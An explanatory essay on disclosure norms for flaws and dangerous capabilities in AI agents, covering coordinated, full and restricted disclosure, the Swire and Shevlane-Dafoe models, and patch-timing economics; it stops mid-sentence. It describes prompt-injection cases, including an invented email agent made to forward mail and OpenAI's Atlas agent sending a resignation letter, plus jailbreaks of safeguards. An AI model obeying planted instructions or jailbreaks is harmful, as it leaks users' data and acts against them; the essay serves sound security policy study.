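# Disclosure Norms for Vulnerabilities and Dangerous Capabilities Found in AI Agents

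## What is found in AI agents, and the steps from discovery to publication

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling others about a security weakness in a product. Usually the company that can fix the weakness hears first and the public hears later. Software specialists have argued since the early 1990s over how long the company should have to fix it and how much the public should then learn. People who test AI agents now face the same questions. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code editor.

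The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a US-government-funded team at Carnegie Mellon University that relays vulnerability reports between researchers and companies. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, written by its staff, reduces coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) to two questions. Everyone involved keeps asking what they should do with what they know, and who else needs to know what and when, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

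### An invented case

Suppose a company sells an email agent that reads a customer's incoming mail, then drafts and sends replies. A researcher with no ties to the company opens an account and sends herself a test message containing an instruction for the agent to forward her recent correspondence to an outside address. When she asks the agent to summarise her unread mail, it forwards the correspondence. She has found a prompt injection, which is text that someone places in material an agent reads and that the agent then obeys as an instruction.

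Real cases are similar. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes one involving the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser. The company's automated attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and their AI assistants.

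A researcher who discovers a flaw, called the finder, hopes she is the only person who knows about it. The flaw is a vulnerability, a weakness that lets someone break a system's security. Her test message is an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. Someone else may already have found the same flaw, and she has no good way to check. When a second party independently finds a flaw that is still secret, it is called rediscovery. She may also wonder whether the company will sue her or close her account. A safe harbour, which is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from such treatment, would settle that question.

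The researcher reports privately to the vendor, which is whoever makes or runs the affected product. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of reporting systems for AI flaws (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it and the reporter's location, because one model reaches users through many products. If nobody answers, or if the same attack message works on several companies' agents, she can bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. At this point, only the researcher, a few of the vendor's staff and perhaps the coordinator know about the flaw. The time between telling the vendor and telling the public is called the private period, or embargo.

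In triage, the next step, the vendor's security staff try to reproduce the problem, judge how bad it is and decide which other work it should take priority over. Triage is harder than usual for agents because the same message can work on one attempt and fail on the next. If the vendor built its agent on another company's model, it must also decide whether to tell that company. Each additional party makes a leak more likely, as CERT/CC warns, and so does each additional week.

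Engineers then build a fix, and the researcher may test it for them. Customers know nothing yet and are still exposed.

How a fix reaches users depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can replace the model for everyone at once. OpenAI had given all Atlas users a retrained model before it published its account. If customers install the software themselves, there is a patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, describes an earlier delay, when a supplier has a fix ready but the companies that build on its product have not yet put the fix into theirs. An email agent built on someone else's model could face this delay.

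Finally, the vendor, the researcher or both publish. Customers, rival vendors and attackers all learn the same facts on the same day. In CERT/CC's scheme, public awareness comes before deployment, because people who run their own software must hear about a patch before they can install it. With a hosted agent, deployment can come first, and the public may hear only after the danger from that particular message has passed.

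The researcher in this case practised coordinated disclosure, which means she told the vendor privately first and published after a fix or a deadline. Under full disclosure, she would have published all the details immediately, whether or not a fix existed. Under restricted disclosure, she would have given the details only to chosen recipients, with no set date for publication.

### Four kinds of finding

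A flaw, the broadest term for what a researcher might report, is any behaviour or condition that allows a violation of a system's safety or security policy. Longpre and colleagues use the term whether or not there is a malicious attacker and whether or not anyone has been harmed yet. Researchers report four kinds of finding about AI agents, and what counts as a fix differs for each.

The most familiar kind of finding is a conventional software bug. For example, the email agent's server might fail to check whose mailbox a request concerns, so that one customer can read another's mail. The bug doesn't involve the AI model. Once a programmer adds the missing check, requests for another customer's mailbox fail every time. The only remaining step is getting the new version to users because, as Willis puts it, a vulnerability isn't fixed for the end user until they have downloaded and installed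 the update.

Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a website expects ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which force the database to treat the input as data. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because a model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was.

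It is close to a consensus that prompt injection cannot be fully solved. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026; hereafter *SoK*), a survey of such attacks, reports broad agreement that the problem is "not solvable, only containable". OpenAI, which sells these agents and presumably has an incentive to say otherwise, calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) go further in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* and offer an impossibility argument. An agent has to judge from context whether a given flow of information is appropriate. An attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the rules to stop this will also block legitimate flows. For example, an email agent that may send invoices to the accountant has to decide who the accountant is, and an attacker can send it a plausible email to mislead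 it.

The argument has less force against a vendor willing to give up some usefulness. An agent that cannot send mail cannot leak anything by mail, even if it is misled. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, finds that hard limits on an agent's actions give strong guarantees but reduce flexibility, while the other defences lower the risk without removing it. So when a vendor announces a fix for a prompt injection, customers would want to know whether that message and similar ones now succeed less often, or whether a successful one can no longer do much damage.

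A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. People often confuse it with prompt injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates the two by who attacks and why. A jailbreaker is typically the user, who wants prohibited content. In the invented case of prompt injection, the attacker is a stranger and the user is the victim. A customer who persuaded the email agent to write a fraud campaign would have jailbroken it. A jailbreak is universal if it works across many harmful requests.

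Vendors can respond by training the model to refuse, or by adding a classifier guardrail, a separate filter that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Neither removes the underlying ability. A vendor can show only that the reported input and the variants its staff tried no longer work.

The fourth kind is a dangerous-capability finding: evidence that a model can do, or help someone do, serious harm. Suppose the researcher learns that the model behind the email agent can break into well-defended company networks with little human help. Nobody tricked it and no code failed. Whether this even counts as a flaw depends on what the vendor's policy promised. The nearest established term is the safety engineer's "hazard", which Longpre and colleagues define as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, an incident being a real event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. (They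 define "vulnerability" in the same words and say only that a different profession uses it.)

The vendor cannot patch a capability, but it can withhold the model, limit who may use it, try to train the capability out, or add safeguards that a later jailbreak may defeat. Outsiders can strengthen whatever the model threatens, in this example the networks. If the vendor has released the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

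One investigation can turn up several of these. A researcher may need a jailbreak to reveal a capability, or use a prompt injection to reach an ordinary bug. Reporting them separately helps because different people will have to deal with them.

### How much detail to publish

Besides choosing a date, the finder has to choose a level of detail. In the invented case there are four:

- That a problem exists: a researcher reported a security flaw in this email agent on a certain day.
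- Its general type: the agent obeys instructions in incoming mail.
- The method: where the text has to go, and what sort of wording gets past the safeguards.
- Working exploit material: the message itself, ready to send.

CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* calls stopping partway down this list "limited disclosure". The finder withholds the exploit or other technical details to slow attackers, but tells users enough to protect themselves. In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began publishing the top level first, in a trial that Willis announced. Within about a week of each report, it published the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date its deadline would expire. It kept all technical details private until later.

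In ordinary software, it often takes a lot of work to get from the third level to the fourth, and even to turn a demonstration into a usable attack. Google Project Zero (2019) defends publishing proof-of-concept code, a program that demonstrates the weakness, by arguing that in almost all cases an attacker would need to do substantial further research before using it on anyone. That defence looks weak for prompt injections and jailbreaks, because the exploit is often a paragraph of text that anyone can copy.

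Some AI researchers describe attacks only in general terms. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of jailbreaks against models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, names the kinds of framing that worked, such as presenting a request as academic, but withholds the exact prompts. Its author told no vendor before publication, reasoning that these framings were already widely known. That reason seems insufficient, because a vendor may know that academic framings exist without knowing which ones succeed against its current model.

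*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) followed a more elaborate plan for disclosing weaknesses in language-model systems. Its public materials contain sanitised prompts, scoring rules and summary results. A restricted set, with full transcripts, goes only to affected vendors and to peer reviewers under confidentiality. Reviewers and vendors can also get a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets an auditor confirm everyone received the same unaltered files.

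Even the first level of disclosure, reporting only that a particular model has a dangerous capability, may help attackers by showing them which model to try. Risks that come from spreading true information are called information hazards.

### Disclosure norms from 1993 to 2025

Bugtraq, an email list for open discussion of security holes, started in 1993. *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Rauch, 1999) describes it as a reaction against closed lists on which self-described experts kept the details to themselves. Rauch had a stake in the list as a founder of SecurityFocus, the company that ran it by then. Repairs were slow in Bugtraq's early years. In an April 1994 exchange on the list, which survives in a post by Simmons (1994), the optimistic view was that the time from the discovery of a bug to its widespread repair might fall from years to months.

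Bugtraq became the home of full disclosure, though its practice was milder than the term suggests. According to Rauch, the list always encouraged members to notify vendors before posting, and many waited until the vendor had a chance to respond. By July 2002 some readers thought the list had become too mild and launched a rival, Full-Disclosure. Richter (2002) replied to the announcement that full disclosure meant giving vendors the information and warning them to fix the bug because the details would leak within two weeks, and that it had never meant publishing as fast as possible.

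Many people believed that CERT/CC, by contrast, told only vendors what it knew, as the security specialist Russ Cooper remarked in Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*. Hernan (2000) then announced on Bugtraq, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that from 9 October 2000 CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

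In the Q&A accompanying its policy, CERT/CC (2000) defended the 45-day deadline as a compromise. It said 45 days was already "a pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet" and that a shorter one would not realistically help. The team also refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, few people benefit from them compared with the number who get hurt. Allan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training body, disagreed with the deadline, telling Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days".

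Project Zero began work in 2014 and gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade, and Google Project Zero reports that many fixes took over six months and some never came. It calls that older arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", though most people now also use the term for private reporting with a deadline. A vendor that has nearly finished a fix can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw against real users, the deadline is seven days. In 2021, Project Zero also began waiting 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the technical details, so that users could install it (Willis, 2021).

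The team has rarely made exceptions to these rules. Willis (2020) counted two in the team's first five years, and by July 2025 the total had reached 10 out of 2,103 cases. One exception was for Spectre and Meltdown, a family of weaknesses in computer processors, for which the team allowed 216 days.

CERT/CC kept its 45-day deadline, so just before the changes of 2026 the two best-known deadlines, CERT/CC's and Project Zero's, differed by a factor of two. The two teams also differed on who may see a report before publication. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team shares unpublished reports with anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including outside experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure it believes to be at risk. Project Zero refuses requests for early access by default, even from organisations the vulnerability affects. Its researchers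 say that sharing under embargo has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

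## Three positions on publication

CERT/CC and Project Zero disagree about how long the private period should last, but both think that vendors should get one and that it should end. Defenders of full disclosure don't think a finder owes the vendor any private period. Defenders of restricted disclosure think some details should stay private permanently.

Everyone involved says they want to keep users safe. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who founded a security company, plots the danger from a flaw against time and calls the area under the line the window of exposure. The danger is slight while nobody knows about the flaw, and it grows as news spreads. It jumps by orders of magnitude once someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people attack. After a patch comes out, the danger falls, but never to zero, because many people don't install patches.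 Publishing at once increases the danger but shortens it if the vendor hurries, while secrecy keeps the danger low but may let it last for years. Which approach produces the smaller area depends on how vendors and attackers behave, and the three camps make different assumptions about that.

### Full disclosure

Supporters of full disclosure argue that users can protect themselves if they know about a flaw, that vendors repair flaws only under pressure, and that attackers may already know about the flaw.

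Cartwright (2013), in the FAQ of the Full-Disclosure mailing list, says the point of giving all the details is to let users make an informed decision. Rauch writes that a system administrator can use those details to test her own network for the flaw and, until the vendor releases an official patch, can use a stopgap that another reader has written. In the invented case of the email agent, a customer who learned that the agent obeys instructions in incoming mail could take away its permission to send, without a patch. She wouldn't need to see the attack message, so this benefit doesn't require publishing everything.

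Rauch also thinks publication teaches programmers not to repeat mistakes. His example is the buffer overrun, an error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. He credits open discussion with reducing new exploits of this kind from ten a week to a trickle. That judgment was premature, since two years later the Code Red worm spread through a buffer overrun in Microsoft's web server.

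In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier argues that software companies have little economic reason to fix vulnerabilities that stay secret. He calls vulnerabilities "largely an externality", meaning that other people suffer most of the losses. Customers lose their data, while the company loses some reputation, and only if the public finds out. A shrewd company therefore treats a flaw as a public-relations problem, and anyone who wants a patch has to make that problem worse. By Schneier's account, researchers first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. When researchers announced flaws without the details, companies called the flaws theoretical. Companies started fixing them only after researchers published everything. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, he compares this to telephone networks, where public reporting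 of outages forces companies to improve their service and lets customers compare providers.

He gives the example of Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video in 2001 but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the break as theoretical and maintained that the system was secure, and prospective buyers could not check that claim without the details.

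The third claim is that secrecy doesn't keep flaws from attackers. In *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome* (2008), Schneier lists three assumptions behind secrecy: that criminals do no research, that nobody else will find the same flaw, and that nobody will leak it. He thinks all three are false. Rauch likewise writes that attackers often hold an exploit for months or years before anyone tells the vendor. But the case for secrecy doesn't require these assumptions to hold every time. Three months of secrecy protects users if attackers usually need longer than that to find the flaw. Showing that attackers sometimes find a flaw first therefore doesn't settle the question, which depends on how often they do.

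Even the best-known advocates of full disclosure don't publish everything immediately. Schneier would warn the vendor that he was going to publish in a few weeks, and then do so. He calls it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He also opposes publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when the flaws are hard to fix and their abuse would cause serious harm. Bugtraq's moderator, who went by Aleph One, advised finders in *Administrivia* (1999) to give the vendor a week or two to reply, and then whatever time seems appropriate for a repair.

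People disagree about what to do when they can't have their first choice. Aleph One would rather see someone publish a flaw without telling the vendor than keep it secret, while most vendors would prefer that it stay secret.

It is unclear how far Schneier would apply these essays to AI. His blog post *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) reproduces, without comment, the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official. Hathaway writes that AI models now find exploitable flaws at unprecedented speed, and that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort. Her position is very different from the public disclosure practiced on Bugtraq, but the post doesn't show whether Schneier agrees with her.

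### Coordinated disclosure

Supporters of coordinated disclosure accept most of what Schneier says about vendors, but they want users to have a fix by the time attackers get the details. In *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?*, CERT/CC cites research at Carnegie Mellon, its own university, which found that neither immediate full disclosure nor complete secrecy is best for society. CERT/CC itself argues that publishing a flaw before anyone has reviewed or mitigated it only exposes the public to attack.

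The argument for ending the private period on a fixed date comes partly from CERT/CC's history. The team began in 1988 as a clearing house for reports and, according to Schneier, published only once a fix was available. Vendors therefore had no reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. Under a deadline, a vendor knows the flaw will be made public whether or not its engineers have finished the fix.

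A deadline also restrains finders. In its policy, CERT/CC argues against keeping quiet when no fix exists, because finders who see no responsible route to publication often feel they have no choice but to publish on their own to coerce the vendor. It also warns that vendors known for mistreating people who report flaws, or for being slow, may lose the private period and learn about a flaw at the same time as the public.

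Schneier approves of this arrangement but thinks private reporting "remains a good idea only as long as full disclosure is the threat". If a vendor could forbid publication by contract, or persuade a court to forbid it, the deadline would no longer put pressure on the vendor.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make the case for jailbreaks in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an outside researcher. They argue as follows:

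- A company that learns of a jailbreak can usually fix it, so telling the company does some good.
- Until then, publishing a powerful jailbreak is dangerous, because criminals could use it to extract dangerous information from the model.
- Permanent silence is also dangerous, because rival companies may have the same weakness, and because neither governments nor the public can see how large the risk is or how fast companies respond to it.

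They conclude that researchers should accept a limited embargo, preferably run by an independent clearinghouse, and then be free to publish. In October 2025 one of them, Barton-Cooper, directly emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. This is one case, but Schneier complained about the same behaviour in software companies.

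Barton-Cooper and Gleave would publish less than Project Zero does. They would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the company has fixed the problem or the embargo has run out, but confidentiality agreements would still cover the full prompts and the harmful outputs. Their position combines coordinated disclosure of a jailbreak's existence and general type with restricted disclosure of the attack itself. This seems a sensible compromise when the attack is text that anyone can paste, but it leaves most outsiders unable to check the repair. Schneier wanted researchers to publish demonstration code partly because he thought it was the only way to verify that a patch worked.

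### Restricted disclosure

The argument for restricted disclosure is that some details help attackers more than they help defenders, and publishing them can't be undone. A finder who withholds them today can still publish them next year.

Scott Culp, then the manager of Microsoft's security response centre, set out the vendor's position in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). Over the previous year, five computer worms, including Code Red, had caused billions of dollars of damage. Each exploited a vulnerability for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. The worms used the published techniques, in some cases with identical code and file names.

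Culp didn't think the instructions had helped defenders. He argued that an administrator doesn't need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, just as someone with a headache doesn't need to know how to cause one to take an aspirin. He also didn't think the instructions had scared people into protecting themselves. Vendors had released patches before the worms appeared, sometimes as much as a year earlier, but few people had installed them. Culp wanted finders to work privately with the vendor until the patch was ready. They should then publish which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do and how users could protect themselves, but not how to exploit the flaw.

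The worms suggest that publishing an exploit can be harmful even after the vendor has fixed the flaw, which would count against Project Zero's practice as well as Bugtraq's. They don't show that researchers published too early, because vendors had already fixed these flaws. But Culp chose five cases that had ended badly, and without the published code someone might still have written the worms, only later or less well. Culp had also compared publication to yelling "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there really was a fire. Schneier argued that vendors had ignored flaws until researchers began publishing them, and that full disclosure "helps much more than it hurts". He also questioned Microsoft's motives, since it is much easier for a vendor to suppress information than to fix its products.

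The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more general argument in *Information Hazards* (2011). He counts risks from the possible spread of true information as well as from its actual spread. Several of his categories roughly match the levels of detail a finder can choose between.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A ready-to-paste jailbreak prompt would also be one. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out. Showing that something is possible can be enough to create this hazard, as with the nuclear bomb. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something people could already have known. An adversary has to search among countless ways to do harm, so a warning that singles out the most potent one saves the adversary work.

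Attention hazards are a problem for the argument that information can be published because it is already public. *ADVERSA* makes this argument about jailbreak framings. Bostrom considers it a mistake to assume that further discussion of a public idea can do no more harm.

Bostrom's paper supports looking hard at each finding before publishing it, but not a blanket rule of confidentiality. He warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing. He also says that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on how insiders get status and power from their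 access to secrets. At the end he leaves open whether society should start choosing which knowledge to promote, or stay committed to free inquiry and accept the resulting harms.

AI companies' confidential programmes for reporting jailbreaks do have such a rule. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise these programmes but concede that they address the serious risk that a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the company can respond and someone uses it to do harm. That reason no longer applies once the company has a fix, yet Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement covers resolved jailbreaks too. Secrecy could still be justified after a fix because the same jailbreak might work on another company's model, but then that company needs to be told, and the agreements don't clearly allow it. Anthropic has also argued that without a legitimate, well-paid channel, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak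 on the black market. This is a good reason to pay finders but has little to do with whether they should stay silent.

### Swire's model of disclosure in computer security

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, noticed that computer security specialists say there is "no security through obscurity", while the military holds the opposite, that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to work out when each is right.

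Swire asks how much a disclosure helps attackers, by revealing a weakness they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them how to fix the weakness or alerting more of them to it. If each answer is either "a little" or "a lot", there are four cases, which he names after the settings where they are typical.

| | Helps defenders a little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
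| **Helps attackers a little** | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Open source: disclose |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh the two effects, and tell trusted defenders if possible |

Swire (2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves to explain why computer security would so often belong in the open-source box, in an early draft of *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. The pit works well on the first trespasser. If he survives, he'll step around it next time, and he may tell his friends where it is. The owner can restore the surprise by digging new pits and filling in old ones between attacks. By contrast, a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times and learn nothing.

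The value of hiding a defence depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, how easily they can tell one another, and whether the defender changes the defence between attempts. With mass-market software, nearly all of these factors favour the attacker, so secrecy protects it much less than it protects a military base. An attacker can buy a copy, attack it a thousand times at home and post the results for everyone else.

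Swire concludes that secrecy is useful more often than open-source advocates admit. They assume that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people, and each of these assumptions can be wrong. Swire compares the belief that attackers already know about a flaw to the efficient-markets hypothesis, the theory that share prices already reflect the available information. Disclosure does the most good when there are many independent users, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody has the authority to make them all adopt a defence.

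An agent that runs on its vendor's servers meets only some of these conditions. Attackers can open an account and probe it easily, as they can with ordinary software, so a secret flaw may not stay secret. But the vendor can also change the defences for every customer overnight. A private report to the vendor may therefore provide most of the protection that would otherwise require public disclosure. This argument is much weaker if the vendor ignores the report, or if the same attack works on agents from many other companies.

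Swire's draft also explains why vendors shouldn't make the final decision on disclosure. He expects companies with monopoly power to hide more than is good for society. He expects the same of government agencies, which face no market test.

Security specialists had mixed reactions to Swire's paper. In *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Adam Shostack called it a great paper but noted that its model is "semi-mathematical", since it ranks its variables as high or low instead of giving them numbers. This limits the model's usefulness because in most disputed cases disclosure helps both attackers and defenders quite a lot, so a finder needs to know which effect is larger.

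*Security by Obscurity*, a post on a Princeton technology-policy blog, argues that Swire slightly misses the point of the programmers' slogan. The slogan is usually traced to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, the principle that designers should rely on a secret key, which they can replace if it leaks, and never on a secret design. On that reading, the slogan allows plenty of secrecy, but an unpatched flaw is a poor secret to rely on because the vendor can't replace it like a leaked key.

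Swire also sent the paper to the Full-Disclosure list, where Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity told him not to publish it. Swire had written that there is no logical or necessary difference between computer security and physical security. Aitel called this "simply wrong", because people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a hacked computer. In *Security & Obscurity* (2004), the two argue about repeated attacks. Aitel said an attacker can run any program as many times as an attack requires. Swire replied that this isn't true of software on someone else's system if the attacker lacks continuous access. Many AI agents now run on someone else's system, so Swire's exception matters more than it did in 2004. The protection is limited because an attacker can pay for access, but the vendor can at least watch the attempts and close the account.

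### Shevlane and Dafoe's model of publishing AI research

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, researchers affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, address a similar question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publishing AI research can help people misuse the technology, and it can also help others protect against misuse. They ask which effect is larger and what the answer depends on. Their main factors are:

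- Counterfactual possession: would attackers or defenders have got the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves?
- Capacity to absorb and apply it: can the people who read the research understand it, and do they have the skills and resources to use it?
- Resources for finding a solution: how many more people will work on a defence once the problem is public?
- Availability of a solution: is there an effective defence to be found?
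- Cost of spreading the solution: how hard is it to get the defence to everyone who needs it?

Shevlane and Dafoe's model covers defence in much more detail than Swire's. Swire asks how much disclosure helps defenders, while Shevlane and Dafoe break that help into steps, each of which can fail. For example, extra researchers don't help if there is no solution to find, and a solution helps little if it takes ten years to reach people.

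These factors favour defence in the case of software vulnerabilities. Once engineers know about a missing check, they can usually add it, and the new version is easy to copy. Attackers may also find the vulnerability independently, so publication may tell some of them nothing new. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that disclosing software vulnerabilities often favours defence, but they object that people debating AI publication have adopted this conclusion, along with the vocabulary of computer security, without checking whether the same conditions hold.

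The assumptions behind disclosing software vulnerabilities may well not hold for AI research. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method for imitating anyone's voice from a short recording. The method exploits people's trust in a familiar voice on the telephone. No vendor can patch that, and teaching everyone to be suspicious would be slow and would make telephones less useful. Bostrom's pathogen raises the same problem, since a published genome is available at once and a vaccine takes time to develop and distribute. A vulnerability report also loses most of its value to attackers once everyone has the patch, whereas a method for doing something new stays useful. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore want AI researchers to draw on a broad set of neighbouring fields and develop their own policy.

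Barton-Cooper and Gleave come to nearly the opposite conclusion about jailbreaks. They think the AI industry should adopt the coordinated disclosure that cybersecurity developed decades ago. Google's position is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's. It doesn't believe disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, saying some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

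The two pairs of authors disagree less than it seems, because they discuss different things. A jailbreak is a flaw in one company's safeguards, which that company can at least partly fix. The dangerous capability those safeguards are meant to block is more like the voice imitation method. Security norms could suit the jailbreak but not the finding that the model can help build a weapon. If Google is right that jailbreaks take years to fix, though, a 90-day deadline is a poor fit even for the jailbreak.

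Shevlane and Dafoe's model covers only misuse. Publication also lets other scientists check and build on a result, and it helps the public learn what companies are selling. Someone could accept that publishing a finding slightly increases misuse and still think it worth publishing.

### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether users have a right to know about a risk they can do nothing about, but most of it depends on five questions of fact.

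Schneier thinks publicity is the only thing that makes vendors fix flaws. Culp warned that if openness leads to attacks, vendors will find other ways to protect their customers. Economists have measured how long vendors take to release patches to test whether they act sooner when they expect publicity. If vendors patched just as quickly after a private report with no deadline, both full disclosure and fixed deadlines would lose much of their justification.

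The evidence on how many attacks publication causes includes Culp's five worms and Rauch's example of a flaw in Microsoft's web server, which left millions of machines vulnerable but led to relatively few attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* has better data, and reports that full disclosure makes attacks spread faster and further than limited disclosure does. This doesn't settle whether full disclosure is worse overall, because faster repairs could still shorten the time that systems are exposed.

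The question of how often two people find the same flaw underlies the whole debate, according to Ozment's dissertation on software vulnerabilities. If rediscovery is common, each extra week of secrecy is risky and permanent secrecy is nearly pointless, but if it is rare, a vendor can take its time without much danger to users.

Restricted disclosure works only if the chosen recipients act on what they learn and don't leak it. Its critics expect that companies won't act on the reports and that customers, unaware of the findings, will keep trusting products they would otherwise avoid.

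Finally, coordinated disclosure assumes that someone can fix the problem during the private period. If no one can, the deadline only determines when attackers find out. Software specialists could treat this as a rare exception, as Schneier did with air traffic control and as CERT/CC does when it allows extra time for changes to a technical standard. For AI agents it may be the normal case, since vendors can probably only contain prompt injection and can't patch a dangerous capability at all.

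## Whether publicity makes vendors fix flaws sooner

A vendor that learns of a flaw can move engineers off other work and ship a fix within days, or it can leave the repair for a later release. Schneier argues that vendors delay whenever they can keep the flaw quiet. Economists and security researchers have tested this claim using patch dates and share prices. Their results mostly support him, but there is better evidence that the threat of publication speeds up fixes than that publication itself does.

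### The vendor's choice

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, treat the vendor as choosing the release time that minimises its own costs. Developing a patch costs less if the engineers can take longer over it. But customers lose more to attackers the longer the flaw stays open, and the vendor bears some share of those losses, for example through lost sales. So it picks the time t that makes this sum smallest:

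C(t) + λ × L(t)

Here C is the cost of developing the patch, L is customers' losses up to the day the patch ships, and λ is the fraction of those losses that the vendor bears. When Schneier calls vulnerabilities an externality, he means that λ is small.

The vendor delays a fix until waiting another day would add as much to its share of the losses as it would save in development costs. After publication, more attackers know about the flaw, so each day of delay adds more to the vendor's losses and the vendor fixes the flaw sooner.

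In an invented example, finishing a patch in t days costs 900,000/t dollars, so a 60-day repair costs 15,000 dollars and a 30-day repair costs 30,000. Attacks cost customers 1,000 dollars a day while the flaw is secret and 4,000 dollars a day once it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses, which stop when the patch ships.

| What the finder does | Patch ships on day | Customers lose (dollars) |
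|---|---|---|
| Never publishes | 60 | 60,000 |
| Publishes at once | 30 | 120,000 |
| Sets a 45-day deadline | 45 | 45,000 |
| Sets a 20-day deadline | 30 | 60,000 |

Publishing a flaw immediately halves the repair time but doubles the harm. The 45-day deadline does better because the vendor finishes just in time, so nobody publishes an unpatched flaw. The 20-day deadline is too short because missing it by ten days is cheaper for the vendor than rushing.

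Other numbers would give a different ranking. Publication might make customers blame the vendor, so that it bore all their losses, while only doubling the daily damage. The vendor would then finish the patch in about 21 days, and customers would lose about $42,000, less than under any policy in the table. So a faster patch isn't enough to justify full disclosure, because customers' losses also depend on how many attacks publication causes.

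### Patch times from 2000 to 2003

To test the model, Arora and colleagues combined CERT/CC and SecurityFocus records on 420 vulnerabilities from 2000 to 2003. One vulnerability often affects several vendors' products, so this gave them 1,429 vulnerability-vendor pairs. They estimated how the chance of a patch changed once a flaw became public.

They found that disclosure multiplies the "instantaneous probability" of a patch by nearly two and a half. This figure is a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which vendors patch the flaws that are still open. If vendors patched 2% of the remaining secret flaws on a given day, they would patch about 5% of the remaining public ones. The estimates imply an expected patch time of 28 days if the flaw is public from the start, against 63 days if it stays secret. (63 divided by 28 is a little less than 2.5. A hazard ratio translates exactly into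 average times only if the daily rate never changes.)

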